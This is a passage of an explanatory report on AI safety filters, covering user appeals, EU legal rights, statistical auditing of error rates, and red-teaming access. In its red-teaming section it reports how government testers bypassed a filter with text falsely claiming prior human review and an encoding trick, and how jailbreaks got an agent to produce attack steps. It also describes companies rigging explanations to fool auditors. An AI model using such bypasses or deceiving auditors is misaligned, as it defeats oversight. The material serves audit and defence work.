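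Platforms also reverse many of their own decisions. Maynard, in *DSA appeals do they work*, calculates from the platforms' reports for the second half of 2025 that about four in ten internal complaints succeeded, although a handful of companies account for most of them. Overturn rates range from 3% to 88%, and an outsider can learn at least as much from them about the appeal process as about the original decisions.

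### When AI also handles the appeal

In March 2026, Meta announced that it would give AI a larger role in deciding which accounts break its rules and in handling appeals. *Meta’s AI moderation is wrongly banning accounts* (Constantin, 2026), which draws on New York Times reporting, describes a couple in Portugal who ran an English-teaching business with nearly a million followers. Meta accused them of fraud and rejected their appeal a week later, adding, "You cannot request another review of this decision." More than 60,000 people have signed a petition asking for explanations and human review.

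Meta replied that its new tools make 13% fewer mistakes than its human staff and catch 10% more violations, and that older tools had banned the five accounts the newspaper asked about. The couple's case is therefore poor evidence against the new system. But Meta's figures compare the accuracy of moderation decisions, and a good appeal reviewer also needs to notice what the first decision missed. A second copy of the same model, reading the same content, would probably repeat most of the first one's mistakes, however accurate it was. A less accurate reviewer with access to the engineer's code repository could correct more of them.

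In a similar case of Constantin's, Meta deleted a Juneteenth organiser's accounts over alleged child exploitation material. Hackers had seized the accounts, which a reviewer could not have learned from the material alone. The organiser sent identity documents, complained to a US regulator and wrote to Meta employees on LinkedIn, but recovered the accounts only after the newspaper stepped in.

### Whether appeals feel fair

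Companies also offer appeals hoping that people will accept decisions more readily. Kristen Vaccaro, Christian Sandvig and Karrie Karahalios (2020) tested this in *At the End of the Day Facebook Does What It Wants*. In a large online experiment on social media moderation, they compared several appeal designs with no appeal. None of the designs made people see the decision as fairer, the system as more accountable or trustworthy, or themselves as more in control.

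The participants' appeals may explain the result. Many disputed the decision itself, but others objected to automated moderation, to its inconsistency, or to moderating such content at all. A form that can only reverse one decision can't resolve those broader objections, nor could it resolve an engineer's objection that the safety margin is a bad policy.

Later experiments are more encouraging, though they used hypothetical decisions. In *What's the Appeal?* (Lyons, Wijenayake and colleagues, 2022), people chose between ways of reviewing an algorithm's decision, and preferred a human reviewer, a chance to take part and a quick result. In *Disentangling Fairness Perceptions in Algorithmic Decision-Making* (2023), Yurrita, Draws and colleagues gave 267 people a loan scenario. Being able to contest the decision made the procedure seem fairer, and explanations made people feel better informed,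 but the researchers found no evidence that human oversight made a difference. People may want a human to hear their own case but take little comfort from general human supervision of a system.

The outcome can matter more than any of this. *Comparing the Perceived Legitimacy of Content Moderation Processes* (Pan, Yakhmi and colleagues, 2022) found that US Facebook users' agreement with a moderation decision affected its perceived legitimacy more than whether contractors, algorithms, experts or a jury of users had made it. A company that judges its appeals by satisfaction will therefore learn mostly how many people won. None of these experiments measured whether appeals corrected mistakes, which is their main purpose for a wrongly banned engineer.

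### What EU law gives the person appealing

Under Article 17 of the DSA, a hosting service, which stores information for its users, generally owes a user a statement of reasons when it restricts their content or account because of what they provided. The statement must give the facts behind the decision, any use of automation, the rule and why the content breaks it, and the ways to contest the decision. Article 20 covers online platforms, which are hosting services that also spread users' content to the public. With an exception for small companies, platforms must accept complaints free of charge for at least six months and may not decide them by automated means alone. Article 21 gives the same users access to the outside dispute bodies.

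It is not yet clear how much of this applies to a chatbot. On 31 August 2026 the European Commission designated ChatGPT a very large online search engine and called it a "hybrid service" (Euronews, *EU places ChatGPT, Reddit and Roblox under strictest digital safety rules*, 2026). Vermeulen and Lemoine (2026) explain in *What ChatGPT’s DSA Designation Means for OpenAI and the EU* that the designation brings risk assessments, independent audits and data access for researchers, starting in January 2027. None of these duties gives a banned user an appeal. Vermeulen and Lemoine add that it remains to be seen whether the Commission will ever designate the chat function separately.

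In *Between search and platform*, Lorente and Gardhouse (2026) argue that ChatGPT is a hosting service because it stores what users type, and that it resembles an online platform because users can build their own versions of it, called GPTs. If they are right about hosting, Article 17 would cover a ban based on someone's prompts. Articles 20 and 21 are much less likely to cover a private request about login code, because nobody has asked ChatGPT to publish it.

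OpenAI and Anthropic define their duties under the EU Digital Services Act differently. OpenAI's *2025 EU Digital Services Act Transparency Report Cover Letter* includes the ChatGPT chat interface among the services it reports on and states that users may challenge "certain" moderation decisions under Article 20. Anthropic's *EU Digital Services Act Transparency Report* (2026) treats only some aspects of Claude.ai as within the law's scope. Anthropic also puts its EU audience well below the 45 million monthly users at which the strictest duties can begin, while OpenAI's *EU Digital Services Act (DSA)* gives 185.6 million for ChatGPT's search function. Article 17 applies to hosting services of any size.

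Data protection law doesn't depend on these categories. Under Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), companies may make fully automated decisions with legal or similarly significant effects on a person only in limited cases. When they rely on a contract or on consent, the person can demand human intervention, give their point of view and contest the decision. Article 15 adds a right to meaningful information about the logic involved. In February 2025 the EU's Court of Justice applied that right to someone who had been refused a phone contract of about ten euros a month because of an automated credit check. The court required an explanation of the procedure and principles actually used. It suggested that it might be enough to describe how different personal data would have changed the result, which is the counterfactual form of explanation for the login block.

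A single blocked request hardly has a significant effect on anyone, but a ban might if a freelance engineer depends on the account. In 2023 an Amsterdam appeal court applied Article 22 of the GDPR to Uber's deactivation of drivers' accounts and found the human involvement little more than symbolic, so a reviewer who only clicks "confirm" may not be enough to avoid Article 22. The GDPR protects people, not companies, so an employer can't invoke it when a developer suspends the whole organisation.

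The AI Act is least useful here. Article 86 gives people a right to an explanation of certain decisions that an organisation makes about them using a high-risk system, and a coding assistant isn't normally classed as high-risk.

| Right | Blocked login request | Banned account |
|---|---|---|
| Statement of reasons (DSA, Article 17) | Doubtful | Plausible, if the chatbot counts as a hosting service |
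| Internal complaint and outside body (DSA, Articles 20 and 21) | Very unlikely | Uncertain, and likeliest for features that publish users' content |
| Human review and information about the logic (GDPR, Articles 22 and 15) | Unlikely | Possible, if the decision was fully automated and the effect significant |
| Explanation of a high-risk system's role (AI Act, Article 86) | No | No |

Even where Article 21 applies, a user needs a body that will hear the case. Appeals Centre Europe takes disputes about six social media services but no AI chatbots. For now, most people appealing an AI developer's decision depend on the procedure the developer chooses to offer.

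### A quick route for the blocked request

This procedure combines parts of the evidence above, and nobody has tested it as a whole. To appeal a single block, the engineer opens a form from the notice. The form already contains the request number, so it needs only one question, "What were you trying to do?", and space for a link. A reviewer answers within a working day, and the engineer uses another model in the meantime.

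The staffing for appeals is manageable. In the earlier example, the filter flagged about 5,000 harmless requests a day. If 3.6% of the users appealed, the rate for Anthropic's bans in late 2025, reviewers would receive 180 appeals a day, which would take nine hours at three minutes each. An easy form might raise the rate to 20%, which would take 50 hours a day, and the developer could then answer groups of similar requests together.

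A successful appeal lets the blocked request through and removes the flag from the account's history. It shouldn't exempt the account from later checks, because an intruder who takes over the account would inherit the exemption.

### A full review for the ban

Suppose instead that nobody corrects the block. The engineer tests the login page for a week, the filter flags twelve requests, and the developer closes the account for repeated violations.

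The engineer sees the reasons for the ban before writing an appeal. An invented notice might read: "We closed your account because of twelve requests between 12 and 18 October about weaknesses in login pages. Our rules forbid help with getting past a login without permission. An automated system made this decision. If you own the site or have permission to test it, send us evidence of this." The developer also lets the engineer open the twelve requests, says how long the review will take, and promises to keep the records until it ends. The notice leaves out scores and thresholds, which would be more useful to an attacker than to the engineer.

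**A fresh reviewer**, who had no part in the ban, receives the material in this order:

1. the rule, and the twelve requests with their files, without scores or verdicts;
2. the engineer's explanation and evidence, with time to check them;
3. the account's sign-ins and its other security requests;
4. a form for a provisional decision and the fact that decided it;
5. the original decision, its rationale and any earlier reviewer's notes.

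The reviewer can still change the decision after the last step, but has to write down why.

The reviewer should judge each of the twelve requests separately, because all twelve flags may come from one mistake. Every request included the same test file of attack strings, so if the first flag was wrong, the rest probably were too, for the same reason. Three wrong flags in a row are therefore much more likely than the one in eight million expected if the filter flagged 0.5% of harmless requests and its errors were independent. A rule that bans accounts after a set number of flags will do the most harm to people whose legitimate work resembles an attack.

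A repository that lists the engineer as a contributor is weak evidence if the person appealing has stolen the engineer's account. The reviewer could check with the employer through a contact already on file. A freelancer could place a short code on the website, which would at least prove that they control it.

The answer to an appeal has to show that someone considered it. It should state the outcome, the conduct and rule at issue, how the reviewer assessed the evidence, whether a person made the decision, and where the user can go next. For the engineer, it might read: "We have reopened your account and removed all twelve flags. Your employer confirmed that you maintain the website, and our rules allow you to test your own code. A member of staff made this decision."

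A rejection needs more detail, since the user has to decide whether to continue. The intruder from the earlier example might receive this: "Your account remains closed. You showed that you have access to one website, but your requests also concerned the login pages of nine other companies. If any of them gave you permission, send us the name of a person we can contact." An honest penetration tester, whom clients pay to attack their systems, could act on that answer but would learn nothing useful from a standard rejection.

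### Correcting the filter

Reopening the account doesn't stop the filter from flagging the engineer again, so the reviewer should record what went wrong, using the same two labels that incident responders use when they close a false flag. Bans need a third label, for cases where the limit on repeated flags was too strict.

The developer then looks for other people with the same problem. In late 2025, Anthropic received about one appeal for every 28 bans, so correcting only the bans that people appeal will miss most of those affected. If test files caused the engineer's flags, staff can search recent bans for similar files and reopen any mistaken bans without waiting for an appeal. OpenAI did something similar in June, when it restored the accounts it had suspended by mistake.

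The developer should test the corrected filter on the engineer's request and on similar-looking harmful requests, which the filter must still block. Successful appeals make poor training data on their own, because they come from people with the time and confidence to write them, and because attackers can appeal too. An attacker who won a few appeals with forged permission letters could train the filter to accept the next forgery.

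## What an external auditor needs

When a developer corrects its filter after an appeal, the developer itself judges whether the correction worked. An external auditor has to check this independently and find out whether the filter makes similar mistakes that nobody appealed. The audit covers the whole filter: how often it wrongly blocks or allows content, whether its decisions follow the written policy, whether it treats languages and groups of people alike, and what changes when the developer updates it.

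### From one explanation to an error rate

An explanation of one decision is useful to an auditor mainly as a lead. For example, the published policy permits engineers to check their own code, but the record of the login block shows that the filter applied its rule about bypassing logins to such a check. The auditor could not have learned this from a table of totals.

The auditor then reviews 200 other cases in which the same rule blocked a user who had uploaded a test file. The fault is widespread if 150 of those users were also checking their own code, and rare if only three were. The auditor needs these cases because the explanation of the engineer's block pointed to the fault but couldn't show how common it is.

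An auditor can't establish a filter's error rate from explanations the developer chose, even a thousand clear and faithful ones, because the developer could have left out the embarrassing cases. Explanations are also little help in finding harmful requests the filter missed, since few systems write one for a request they allow.

### How many clean cases are enough?

Suppose an auditor draws n decisions at random and finds no errors. The true error rate may still be above zero. If it is p, the chance of a clean sample is (1 − p)ⁿ. The auditor looks for the value of p at which that chance falls to 5%:

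(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, so p ≈ 3/n

The 3 comes from the natural logarithm of 0.05, which is about −3. Statisticians call this the rule of three. With 300 clean cases, the auditor can be 95% confident that the error rate is below about 1%, meaning that a filter with a higher rate would produce a clean sample less than 5% of the time. To show that fewer than one allowed request in 10,000 is harmful, the auditor needs about 30,000 clean cases, which would take 500 hours to read at a minute each.

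A single error loosens the bound considerably:

| Errors found | Upper bound | With 300 cases | With 30,000 cases |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3.0/n | 1.0% | 1 in 10,000 |
| 1 | 4.7/n | 1.6% | 1 in 6,300 |
| 2 | 6.3/n | 2.1% | 1 in 4,800 |
| 5 | 10.5/n | 3.5% | 1 in 2,900 |

The auditor should set the sample size in advance, because stopping as soon as the numbers look good gives bounds that are too low.

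These bounds also assume that the auditor's reviewers recognise every error. If they notice only a share s of the harmful requests they read, the bound becomes 3/(n · s). With s at 80%, 30,000 apparently clean cases support a limit of 1 in 8,000. False positives matter more when harm is rare. Reviewers who mislabel 1 in 1,000 harmless requests as harmful would report about 30 false findings in 30,000 cases. If the true rate of harm were 1 in 10,000, they would find only about 3 real ones. A second reviewer should therefore check every finding.

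Even a bound of 1 in 10,000 can be a weak assurance. The service in the responder example handled a million requests a day, and its filter caught 95 of the 100 harmful ones. The bound allows about 99 misses a day, so the auditor could vouch only for a recall of at least 49%, although the true figure is 95%.

### Sampling by score band

An auditor can sample different kinds of requests at different rates, much as an operator can when choosing which records to keep. Here, the auditor takes a separate random sample from each band of scores. In this invented example, which covers a month of cybersecurity requests, the filter blocks any request that scores 0.70 or more.

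| Score | Action | Requests | Sampled | Harmful in sample | Requests per sampled case | Estimated harmful |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.70 and above | Block | 10,000 | 500 | 100 | 20 | 2,000 |
| 0.50 to 0.70 | Allow | 20,000 | 1,000 | 20 | 20 | 400 |
| 0.20 to 0.50 | Allow | 170,000 | 1,000 | 1 | 170 | 170 |
| Below 0.20 | Allow | 800,000 | 1,000 | 0 | 800 | 0 |

The auditor then uses the sampling rates to weight the results back:

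estimated total = Σ x · N/n

Here x is the number of harmful cases found in a band, N is the number of requests in the band, and n is the number sampled. The filter blocked an estimated 2,000 harmful requests and missed an estimated 570, so its precision is 20% and its recall is 78%. Without weights, the auditor would have divided the 21 missed cases by the 3,000 allowed requests in the sample and reported that 0.7% of allowed traffic was harmful. The weighted figure is 0.06%.

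Most of the remaining uncertainty comes from the lowest band, where the auditor found no harmful requests. By the rule of three, the rate there could still be as high as 0.3% after 1,000 clean cases, which in a band of 800,000 means up to 2,400 harmful requests. Recall could then be as low as 40%. The usual margin-of-error formula leaves this out because it assigns zero error to a band with no findings, and would give the number of missed requests as 570 plus or minus 375. Sampling 10,000 cases from the lowest band would be better. If they were all clean, at most about 240 harmful requests would remain there, and recall would be at least 71%, assuming the other estimates are right.

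An attack that fools the filter gets a low score, so the worst failures may sit in the largest and most thinly sampled score band, and more sampling only partly fixes this. The auditor should also draw cases using information from outside the filter, such as requests that a different guard model flags, or earlier requests from accounts that the developer later banned. These extra bands need weights too. For a filter whose scores nearly all lie close to 0 or 1, like the reasoning guard that Na tested, score bands add little and the auditor has to rely on these other signals.

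Experts will disagree about some cases however the auditor samples. If two experts agreed that 100 of the 500 blocked requests were harmful and disagreed about another 30, precision would be between 20% and 26%, before allowing for sampling error. An auditor who settles every dispute by discussion and publishes one number hides this uncertainty, and may also miss a part of the policy that is too vague to apply.

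### Languages, groups and versions

An overall error rate can look good while the filter fails the speakers of one language. If 2% of requests are in Portuguese, a random sample of 300 will include about six of them. If the filter makes no errors on those six, the auditor can conclude only that its error rate in Portuguese is below 39%. To bound the rate at 1% in each of the EU's 24 official languages, the auditor needs 300 cases per language with no errors, or 7,200 in all. Each bound has up to a 5% chance of being wrong, so the chance that at least one of the 24 is wrong could be as high as 71%. Testing about 620 cases per language would reduce that chance to 5%.

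An auditor can look for a difference with less effort by using matched pairs. The auditor writes 500 harmless requests in English, has someone translate them into Portuguese, and sends both versions through the filter. Only pairs with different verdicts are evidence of a difference. Suppose the filter blocks only the English version in 10 pairs and only the Portuguese version in 30. If language made no difference, a split at least this uneven would occur about once in 450 such tests. A second translator should check those 40 pairs, because a slightly more aggressive Portuguese verb could also explain a block.

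In November, OpenAI (2026) published a model card, a document describing how a model works and performs, for a classifier that detects images of child sexual abuse. *More Ways to Protect Children with Coop and a Milestone for Transparency* (2026), by ROOST, a launch partner that makes free safety tools, calls it the first model card for a classifier of this kind. The card breaks down performance by estimated age, race and sex. *OpenAI’s Model Card is a Great Step Forward for Child Safety* (Rodriguez, Matias and colleagues, 2026) points out that, in the test set, the classifier's main signal caught about 61.3% of abuse images tagged as Black, compared with 84.5% to 90.3% for the other racial groups. It missed images tagged as Black between two and a half and four times as often as images in the other groups.

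Neither an explanation of a single image nor an overall recall figure could have revealed that gap. Rodriguez and colleagues credit OpenAI for publishing it and note that other developers of such classifiers publish no cards, so nobody can tell whether theirs do better. An auditor should keep this in mind when the most open company appears to have the worst numbers.

An auditor needs two sets of cases to compare versions of the filter. Running a fixed set through every version shows which decisions changed. But a developer that learns what is in that set can train the filter to pass it, so the auditor also needs a fresh sample for each version.

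An auditor also needs the history of the threshold, because a developer that announced only a rise in recall could be accurate but misleading. In the table of score bands, lowering the threshold from 0.70 to 0.50 would raise recall from 78% to 93%, but the filter would be no better at telling harmful requests from harmless ones. It would also block 19,600 more harmless requests, and precision would fall from 20% to 8%.

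### Why precision on a test set says little about live traffic

As in the responder example, precision falls when harmful content is rare, so the same filter can have different precision on different traffic. Take a classifier that catches 90% of harmful images and wrongly flags 1% of harmless ones. On a test set that is half harmful, its precision is 98.9%. On live traffic in which one image in 10,000 is harmful, it is 0.9%. According to ROOST, OpenAI's card explains that precision on a test set can differ greatly from precision on real traffic. An auditor should treat any precision figure without a description of the traffic as incomplete.

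OpenAI also estimated how the new classifier would perform on user-uploaded images. Newsroom America's *OpenAI Releases Free CSAM Detection Tool and ChatGPT Warnings* (2026) reports that it would flag 48% fewer images than the existing tool while finding roughly the same number of abusive ones, and that flagged images were about twice as likely to contain abuse. The second result follows from the first, because if the number of correct flags stays the same and the total falls to 52%, precision rises by a factor of 1/0.52, or about 1.9. A team deciding how many reviewers to hire also needs to know the actual precision, since a doubling could take it from 1% to 2% or from 40% to 80%.

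Results from early users of the classifier are hard to compare for the same reason. Reviewers at fal confirmed 72% of its high-confidence flags as new abuse material, while invideo AI reported that one in four flagged cases led to a ban. The companies have different users, fal's figure covers only high-confidence flags, and a ban is a different outcome from a confirmed flag, so neither figure can be used to predict a third company's results.

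### What EU audits and reports cover

Article 37 of the EU's Digital Services Act requires the largest online platforms and search engines to pay for an independent audit at least once a year. Sekwenz, Gsenger and colleagues (2025) explain in *Doing Audits Right* that the rules for these audits require the auditor to justify the sample size and sampling method, and to limit the risk of missing a problem. They distinguish samples taken before moderation from samples taken after it. For a safety filter, a sample taken before moderation is drawn from everything people asked, while one taken afterwards is drawn only from what got through, so it can reveal harm the filter missed but not requests it wrongly blocked.

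The first audit reports on social media platforms appeared in late 2024. *Beyond the Checkbox* (2026) examines four of them, including reports by the accounting firms EY (on Facebook and Instagram) and KPMG (on TikTok). These audits test whether a platform has met its legal duties. For automated moderation, one duty is to publish indicators of accuracy and describe how the platform calculated them. A platform could in principle meet that duty even if the published figures showed that its filter was inaccurate.

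The published figures show why someone needs to check them. Trujillo, Tessa and Cresci (2026), in *Disarranged Harmonization of Transparency Reporting by Social Media Platforms*, collected what eight platforms reported about their automated moderation for the second half of 2025. An auditor can test three of those numbers against each other without any further access. Accuracy is the share of all decisions that are right. If accuracy A, precision q and recall r all describe the same content, the share of that content that breaks the rules must be

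p = (1 − A) / [(1 − r) + r(1 − q)/q]

The last column applies this formula to four of the platforms.

| Platform | Accuracy | Precision | Recall | Implied share of rule-breaking content |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Facebook | 100% | 96% | 52% | At most 1% |
| YouTube, user content | 98.92% | 86.35% | 0.15% | 1.1% |
| TikTok | 91.8% | 97.6% | 93.8% | 96% |
| Snapchat | 84% | 94% | 95% | 145% |

Facebook reported perfect accuracy while catching about half of the rule-breaking content, which is possible because harmless posts vastly outnumber rule-breaking ones. A filter that allowed everything would have matched YouTube's accuracy, though YouTube's recall of 0.15% is so low that it may reflect an unusual definition. TikTok's figures are consistent with a test set made up almost entirely of rule-breaking posts, perhaps ones the system had already flagged. Recall on such a set wouldn't show how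 much the filter misses in ordinary traffic.

Snapchat's three figures can't all describe the same content, even allowing for rounding. They may be averages over countries or come from different samples. An auditor should ask each platform for four counts instead: harmful items blocked, harmful items allowed, harmless items blocked and harmless items allowed, with a description of how it chose the items.

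The rules also require accuracy figures for each official EU language. Facebook and Instagram covered all 24, X covered seven, and Snapchat, TikTok and YouTube reported by country instead. Country figures are a poor substitute in a place such as Belgium, which has three official languages.

An auditor can find further problems by comparing a platform's records with each other. Trujillo and colleagues found that YouTube counted about 30 million actions in its report, all taken on its own initiative under its terms of service, while the EU's public database of individual decisions held about 170,000 from YouTube. Such a mismatch is a reason to ask questions, but it doesn't show that the moderation was wrong.

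In *Accounting for Trust and Safety*, a theoretical paper, Agarwal, Sohi and Cornelison (2026), who all work at Meta, also propose comparing a platform's target error rate with the minimum error rate that appeals reveal. In their example, 47,000 of a million removals are reversed. The error rate is therefore at least 4.7%, however unrepresentative the people who appealed, so the platform has broken a promise to keep it at 3% or less. This conclusion would hold unless more than 36% of the reversals were themselves mistakes.

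The check can show that a platform broke a commitment, but it can't show that the platform kept one, and it works only if the platform made a commitment in the first place. EU law requires platforms to report past accuracy, but it doesn't require them to set a target in advance or define what accuracy means. Agarwal and colleagues warn that a platform could therefore define accuracy as the share of decisions not overturned on appeal, and improve the figure by granting fewer appeals.

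This check probably works less well for safety filters than for social media posts. Agarwal and colleagues count a reversal only if the second reviewer saw the same evidence as the first. The engineer won the appeal because the employer confirmed who maintained the website. The filter could not have had that information, so the reversal wouldn't count. An auditor would have to separate appeals that succeeded on the original evidence from those that succeeded on new evidence.

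It isn't clear that the audits ChatGPT faces from January 2027 will reach a filter that blocks a coding request.

### Explanations built to mislead

The faithfulness tests described earlier catch honest mistakes, but an auditor also has to consider that a company may have designed its explanations to pass the audit. Regulation and public image both give companies a reason to appear fair (*Robust ML Auditing using Prior Knowledge*, 2025), which can be easier than being fair.

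Suppose a filter blocks harmless login questions more often in Portuguese than in English. The developer could hide this in several ways.

It could present **a cleaner substitute**. *Fairwashing* (2019) introduced LaundryML, a program that searches simple rule lists for ones that match the real model's decisions but look fairer. A rule such as "block if the message mentions attackers and has an upload" might match 95% of the filter's decisions without mentioning language. In a follow-up, *Characterizing the risk of fairwashing* (2021), Aïvodji, Gambs and colleagues found that such explanations could also justify later unfair decisions they weren't built to explain, and could carry over to other models. They suggest working out how fair and how unfair the model could look under explanations that closely match its decisions. If that range is wide, one favourable explanation is weak evidence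 that the model is fair.

The auditor can also measure how well the substitute matches the filter for each group, as *On the Definition and Detection of Cherry-Picking in Counterfactual Explanations* (2026) describes. If 10% of requests are in Portuguese and the rest are in English, a 95% overall match could mean 97% in English and 77% in Portuguese. That gap would be suspicious but not conclusive, because an honest simplification can also fit some groups better than others.

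The developer could build **a filter that recognises the test**. LIME and SHAP test a filter on altered requests, many of which nobody would type. *Fooling LIME and SHAP* (Slack, Hilgard and colleagues, 2019) shows how to exploit this. A detector sends real cases to a biased model and altered ones to a harmless model, so the explanation describes the harmless model. A developer could likewise send "Check login weaknesses use in" to a filter that ignores language, and the engineer's full sentence to one that doesn't. Testing with complete, natural sentences makes this much harder.

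The developer could also offer **a selective counterfactual**, reporting only one of several changes that would reverse the verdict. If the Portuguese request would pass either without the word "attacker" or in English, the developer can truthfully report the first change and leave out the second.

Finally, the developer could supply **a convenient sample**. *Exposing the Illusion of Fairness* (2025) points out that measures of fairness depend on the data the auditor tests, so a company that chooses the data can influence the result. For example, the developer could hand over genuine Portuguese decisions but leave out most of the wrong blocks, making the rate of wrong blocks look lower than it is.

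*Manipulation-Proof Oblivious Audits against Deceptive Model Providers* (Godinot, Azogagh and colleagues, 2026) describes an audit method that forces a company hiding unfair treatment to falsify many more of its answers, which makes the deception easier to detect. But *Fairness of Explanations in Artificial Intelligence (AI)* (2026) cites a 2022 proof that a company can still hide unfairness from an auditor who sees all its decisions, if the auditor judges the company by explanations written after the decisions.

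The auditor's best protection is therefore to test decisions directly and use the developer's explanations only to decide where to look. Matched requests in English and Portuguese would expose the difference in how the filter treats the two languages, whatever explanation came with each block, provided the filter didn't detect the auditor and respond differently. The classic demonstrations of these tricks used data on income and criminal reoffending, not safety filters, so they show that the tricks are possible but not that developers use them.

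### What each level of access allows

| Access | What the auditor can establish | What the auditor still can't see |
|---|---|---|
| Published reports | Contradictions between figures, and broken promises | Whether the underlying counts are true |
| Query access | How today's filter treats requests that the auditor writes | Ordinary traffic and earlier versions |
| Records | Error rates on real traffic, and changes over time | What the filter would have done with a different request |
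| Filter internals | What drives the scores, and whether a second model answers test cases | Whether the developer really runs this version for customers |

*From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) argues that an auditor should at least be able to send requests and see the results, because this produces concrete evidence about the actual system. In *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits*, Casper, Ezell and colleagues (2024) argue that auditors should also be able to examine the model's weights and internal computations, which helps them search for failures more effectively and better understand their causes. Documents about how the developer trained and tested the system help auditors decide what to test. The two papers are compatible because the first sets only a minimum.

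Query results may not match how a safety filter behaves in practice, although *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* also says that a match is guaranteed. An auditor who sends thousands of questions about breaking into login pages will soon look like an attacker, and the developer may then block more of the account's requests or close the account. If the developer exempts the account, it can identify the audit's requests and treat them differently. The auditor can reduce this problem by spreading some of the tests across ordinary accounts known to only a few people at the developer, then comparing the results with those from the exempt account.

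Records are usually more useful than internals for measuring an ordinary error rate. An auditor with the weights but no traffic can find out why the filter reacts to test files of attack strings, but needs the records to count how many engineers upload them. Records also raise the greatest privacy concerns. The auditor can reduce these by using only request numbers and scores to draw the sample, then reading only the selected conversations, on the developer's own systems. If customers keep the content in their own cloud accounts, the auditor has to ask each one for access, and those that refuse may differ from those that agree.

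Government testers have had unusually deep access to some filters. Anthropic's *Strengthening our safeguards through collaboration with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025) describes work with the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation and the UK AI Security Institute, two government bodies that test AI systems. Anthropic gave them early versions of its filters and models with full safeguards, partial safeguards or none. They also received detailed internal policies, including specific prohibited requests, and could see the filters' scores during testing.

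Scores make testing much more efficient. A tester who sees only "blocked" can't tell whether a wording change lowered the score from 0.95 to 0.72 or had no effect. The government teams found that they could completely bypass an early filter with text that falsely claimed a human had already reviewed the content. They also developed a way to encode harmful exchanges that worked so generally that Anthropic redesigned part of its safeguards instead of blocking that one method.

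This kind of testing differs from an audit of error rates because the teams were searching for weaknesses. One success proves that a weakness exists, but it doesn't show how often people use it, and failing to find another doesn't show that none is left. The access that Anthropic lists includes no sample of ordinary users' requests, so the teams couldn't have used it to measure how many engineers the filter blocks by mistake. The arrangement was also voluntary, and Anthropic chose which findings to describe. An auditor could still ask for the same access to scores and policies, along with a sample of ordinary requests.

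### An evidence request

An auditor should agree with the developer in writing on the following evidence before seeing any results, because a developer that already knows its error rate has a reason to negotiate over definitions.

| Evidence | What to ask for | What the auditor can do with it |
|---|---|---|
| Policy versions | Every version of the written rules, with dates, including the internal instructions for the filter and its reviewers | Judge each case under the rules in force that day |
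| Filter and threshold history | Each change, its date, the reason for it, and the error rates measured before and after | Separate a better filter from a moved threshold |
| Error targets | Any limits on wrong blocks and missed harm, with the date when the developer set them | Compare results with a promise made in advance |
| Index of all decisions | Request number, time, language, score, version and action for every request, without the content | Draw a sample that the developer hasn't chosen |
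| Sampled decisions | The full decision record and content for each selected case, allowed requests included | Estimate precision, recall and differences between languages |
| Reviewer disagreement | Each reviewer's first judgement, made before any discussion | Find vague rules, and report a range where experts differ |
| Appeal outcomes | Each result linked to the original decision, with the reason for any reversal and a note of new evidence | Set a minimum on wrong blocks and bans |
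| The right to re-run cases | Access to earlier versions with their original settings, and permission to change one part of a request at a time | Confirm that the records are genuine, and test the developer's explanations |

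## What red-teamers need, and what can safely be disclosed

Red-teamers look for ways past a safety filter, with the developer's permission, and then help to close them. An auditor can estimate how often the filter fails without knowing how to make it fail. Much of the detail that red-teamers need would be just as useful to someone without permission, so the developer has to decide how much to disclose, and to whom.

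### What a tester has to find out

Suppose an authorised tester builds a practice website, asks an AI model for a working attack on its login page, and gets one. The developer now knows that its safeguards failed, but not where. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Fable 5 describes a two-stage cybersecurity filter. A probe screens all traffic and passes anything suspicious to a language model trained as a classifier. The probe's and classifier's verdicts together determine whether the filter blocks it.

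In a hypothetical test of 100 harmful requests, the probe forwards 98 to the classifier, which blocks 93. Seven get through because the probe misses two and the classifier misses five. Retraining the probe could fix at most two of the seven, but a tester who saw only "not blocked" couldn't tell the developer this. *Stop Testing Attacks, Start Diagnosing Defenses* (2026) likewise proposes sorting failures by which of four checkpoints broke.

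The tester also needs to know which rule applies, if any, and which version of the filter they tested. If no rule covers the request, the filter worked correctly and someone has to rewrite the policy. If the developer has updated the filter since the test, the finding may be out of date.

Red-teamers also need explanations of failed attempts, because a model that doesn't produce an attack may be incapable of it. For its tests, Anthropic chose tasks that the older models Opus 4.6 and 4.7 could usually complete, so that the safeguards would be the likely cause of any failure.

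When a filter flags an attempt can matter as much as whether it does. On ExploitBench, where models try to write attacks on flaws in the Chrome browser's JavaScript engine, Fable 5's filters flagged 407 of 410 attempts, but only after an average of 27 turns. A tester would want to know what the model had already produced by then.

A plain success rate hides all of this. *Beyond Attack-Success Rate* (2026) instead grades the worst action that an AI agent took, and found a defence with a success rate of zero that still let an agent act outside its permitted scope. *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks* (2026) recommends separate figures for how far the model complied, how harmful the result was, what the attack cost, and how much the outcome depended on the test's settings. (A jailbreak is a way of prompting a model past its safeguards.)

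Red-teamers next need to know whether the failure is isolated. The UK AI Security Institute's tests of Fable 5 show how testers can extend an initial finding. Within a few hours, they had a jailbreak that worked on single questions about cyberattacks. After about two more days, they could sometimes get the model, working as an agent, to produce several steps of an attack, but they couldn't reliably get it to complete a whole long task. The institute cautions that these times don't measure how robust the safeguards are, because it had little time and had to adapt its methods.

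Finally, the tester has to check the repair, which takes more than rerunning the original prompts. The figures in this table are invented.

| Test set | Requests | Blocked before the repair | Blocked after |
|---|---|---|---|
| The reported prompts | 200 | 6 | 199 |
| Related harmful requests, kept from the developer | 200 | 20 | 130 |
| Harmless security work that resembles them | 1,000 | 250 | 400 |
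| Ordinary coding | 10,000 | 10 | 40 |

The developer could truthfully announce that the filter now blocks 99.5% of the reported prompts. But it blocks only 65% of the related ones, so it handles the reported examples better than the underlying weakness. It also now blocks 40% of requests from engineers checking their own login code, up from 25%. Wrong blocks on ordinary coding requests rise from 0.1% to 0.4%, or 3,000 more a day on a service that gets a million such requests daily.

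### How much to tell each group of testers

In-house testers can be told everything, because they work beside the people who repair the filter. Contracted testers have signed agreements and known identities, but a leak from them is harder to contain. A public bug bounty, which rewards people for reporting flaws, is open to anyone, including people who plan to use what they learn elsewhere. The following division is a proposal.

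| Detail | In-house | Contracted | Public bounty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Layer that acted or failed | Every layer's result at each step | The layer, for each attempt | The layer, after staff confirm a finding |
| Score and threshold | Both | Scores, for the agreed tests | Neither |
| Rule | All internal instructions | The full rule for the area under test | The published policy and the target tasks |
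| Version | The exact version, with earlier ones to compare | The exact version | A label that changes with each update |
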